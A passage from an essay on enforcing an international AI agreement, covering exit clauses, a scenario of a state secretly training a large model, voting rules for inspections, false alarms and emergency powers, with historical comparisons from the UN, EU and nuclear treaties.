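A government that can leave a global authority later has less reason to attack it before it becomes too strong. Exit clauses should therefore reduce both balancing against the authority while it is forming and secession afterwards. Britain's departure from the European Union in 2020 was bitter but peaceful.

Leaving is also the easiest way for a state to defeat the authority's purpose. The MIRI draft would require a departing state to disable its large clusters first, to limit the damage. An expiry date lets members reconsider the agreement together instead of leaving one at a time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. But New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 with no replacement. An AI agreement would be safer if it continued unless a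 large majority voted to end it.

### A suspected training run

Suppose satellite images and electricity records suggest that a nuclear-armed member state is hiding 20,000 H100 chips at a military base. At the chip speed that Scher and colleagues assume, the base could exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations in about 14 hours, and train a model with 10^26 operations in about two months. If only the larger model is dangerous, the authority has several weeks to act. But if training became three times as efficient each year, after five years the same base could train an equally capable model in under six hours.

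| Rule for inspecting the base | Time to a decision | If the suspicion is right | If the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any major power can veto | None if the state objects | The run continues unless rivals sabotage it | The state keeps its secrets, but nobody believes it |
| A supermajority decides | Days or weeks | The run stops if the state obeys or others can force it to | Inspectors clear the state, which may resent the vote |
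| Inspection is automatic, with sanctions for refusal | About a day | The state has to admit inspectors or pay at once | Inspectors clear the state quickly, unless it refuses in order to protect military secrets |

A veto makes the authority almost useless against the states that matter most. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution against its invasion of Ukraine. But vetoes help keep great powers inside an institution. No permanent member of the Council has left the UN, whereas Japan left the League of Nations after the other members condemned its seizure of Manchuria in a vote it could not block. In the scenario, a state with a veto might continue to allow inspections at all its declared sites, which would have some value.

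The European Union takes many decisions by a vote of at least 55 percent of its member states, representing at least 65 percent of its people. This works well for most laws. In 2015, however, ministers outvoted four countries to share out 120,000 asylum seekers. Hungary, one of the four, took none, even after losing in court. A vote could still be useful against a secret AI training run, because a state may give way when nearly all the others vote against it, and its allies may stop selling it chips.

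Automatic rules allow the fastest action, but somebody still has to apply them and may prefer not to. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection of another, which goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. No member is known to have demanded one, perhaps because each fears being inspected in return. In 2011 the EU made fines for excessive government deficits nearly automatic, but when Spain and Portugal broke the limits, ministers set their fines at zero.

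False alarms are another problem. If the authority checked 1,000 sites every week and each check had a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, there would be about 52 false alarms a year. Imposing sanctions each time would be reckless, so it makes more sense for an alarm to lead automatically to an inspection, and for sanctions to follow only if the state refuses the inspection.

Powerful states may not agree to an automatic rule. Craig notes that when Baruch proposed punishment without a veto in 1946, the Americans knew that the Soviet Union had an atomic project, and Stalin knew that they knew. The Soviets would have been the first to face punishment. An automatic rule therefore moves the dispute from the crisis to the time when states decide whether to join.

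Voting rules also don't settle what to do if the state refuses the inspectors and endures the sanctions. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed that the princes of Europe form a federation and jointly make war on any member that defied it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Such a war against a nuclear power could be as catastrophic as what the authority was trying to prevent. The other members would have to choose between sabotage, which might fail or escalate, and letting the run finish.

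### When there is no time to ask

Someone who shares Bostrom's fears might reply that this is too slow, and that it would be absurd to wait for a vote if a machine that could kill everyone were a few hours from completion. Buchanan and Keohane give this view some moral support. They accept that in extraordinary circumstances an institution might fail one or two of their main conditions and still be legitimate, if there were no workable alternative, doing without it would be bad enough, and it was able and willing to correct its faults. But having the right to act would not make frightened people or rival armies obey it.

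The best answer to the argument from emergency is that people can consent in advance. A fire brigade can break down a door without a vote because people have already agreed that it may. Deudney's interviewer describes a nuclear version, in which a global agency would hold part of the launch codes and release them only when certain criteria were met. An AI agreement could let inspectors cut the power to an undeclared cluster immediately, but require a supermajority to keep it off for more than a month.

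Criteria for emergency powers can't cover every danger, and a leader who wants those powers has a reason to declare an emergency. The Roman Republic partly solved this problem by having one of the consuls name a dictator in a crisis, who could serve for no more than six months. This worked for about three centuries, until generals with loyal armies took the title without the time limit. A global authority should therefore let someone other than its enforcers decide when an emergency exists, and avoid giving the enforcers machines that would still obey them after their powers expired.

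Agreement is also easiest before anyone knows whom the rules will hurt. By 1946 it was already too late to reach that kind of agreement on the atomic bomb. For AI, governments would ideally agree once the danger is clear enough to worry them but before any of them has a secret project to protect.
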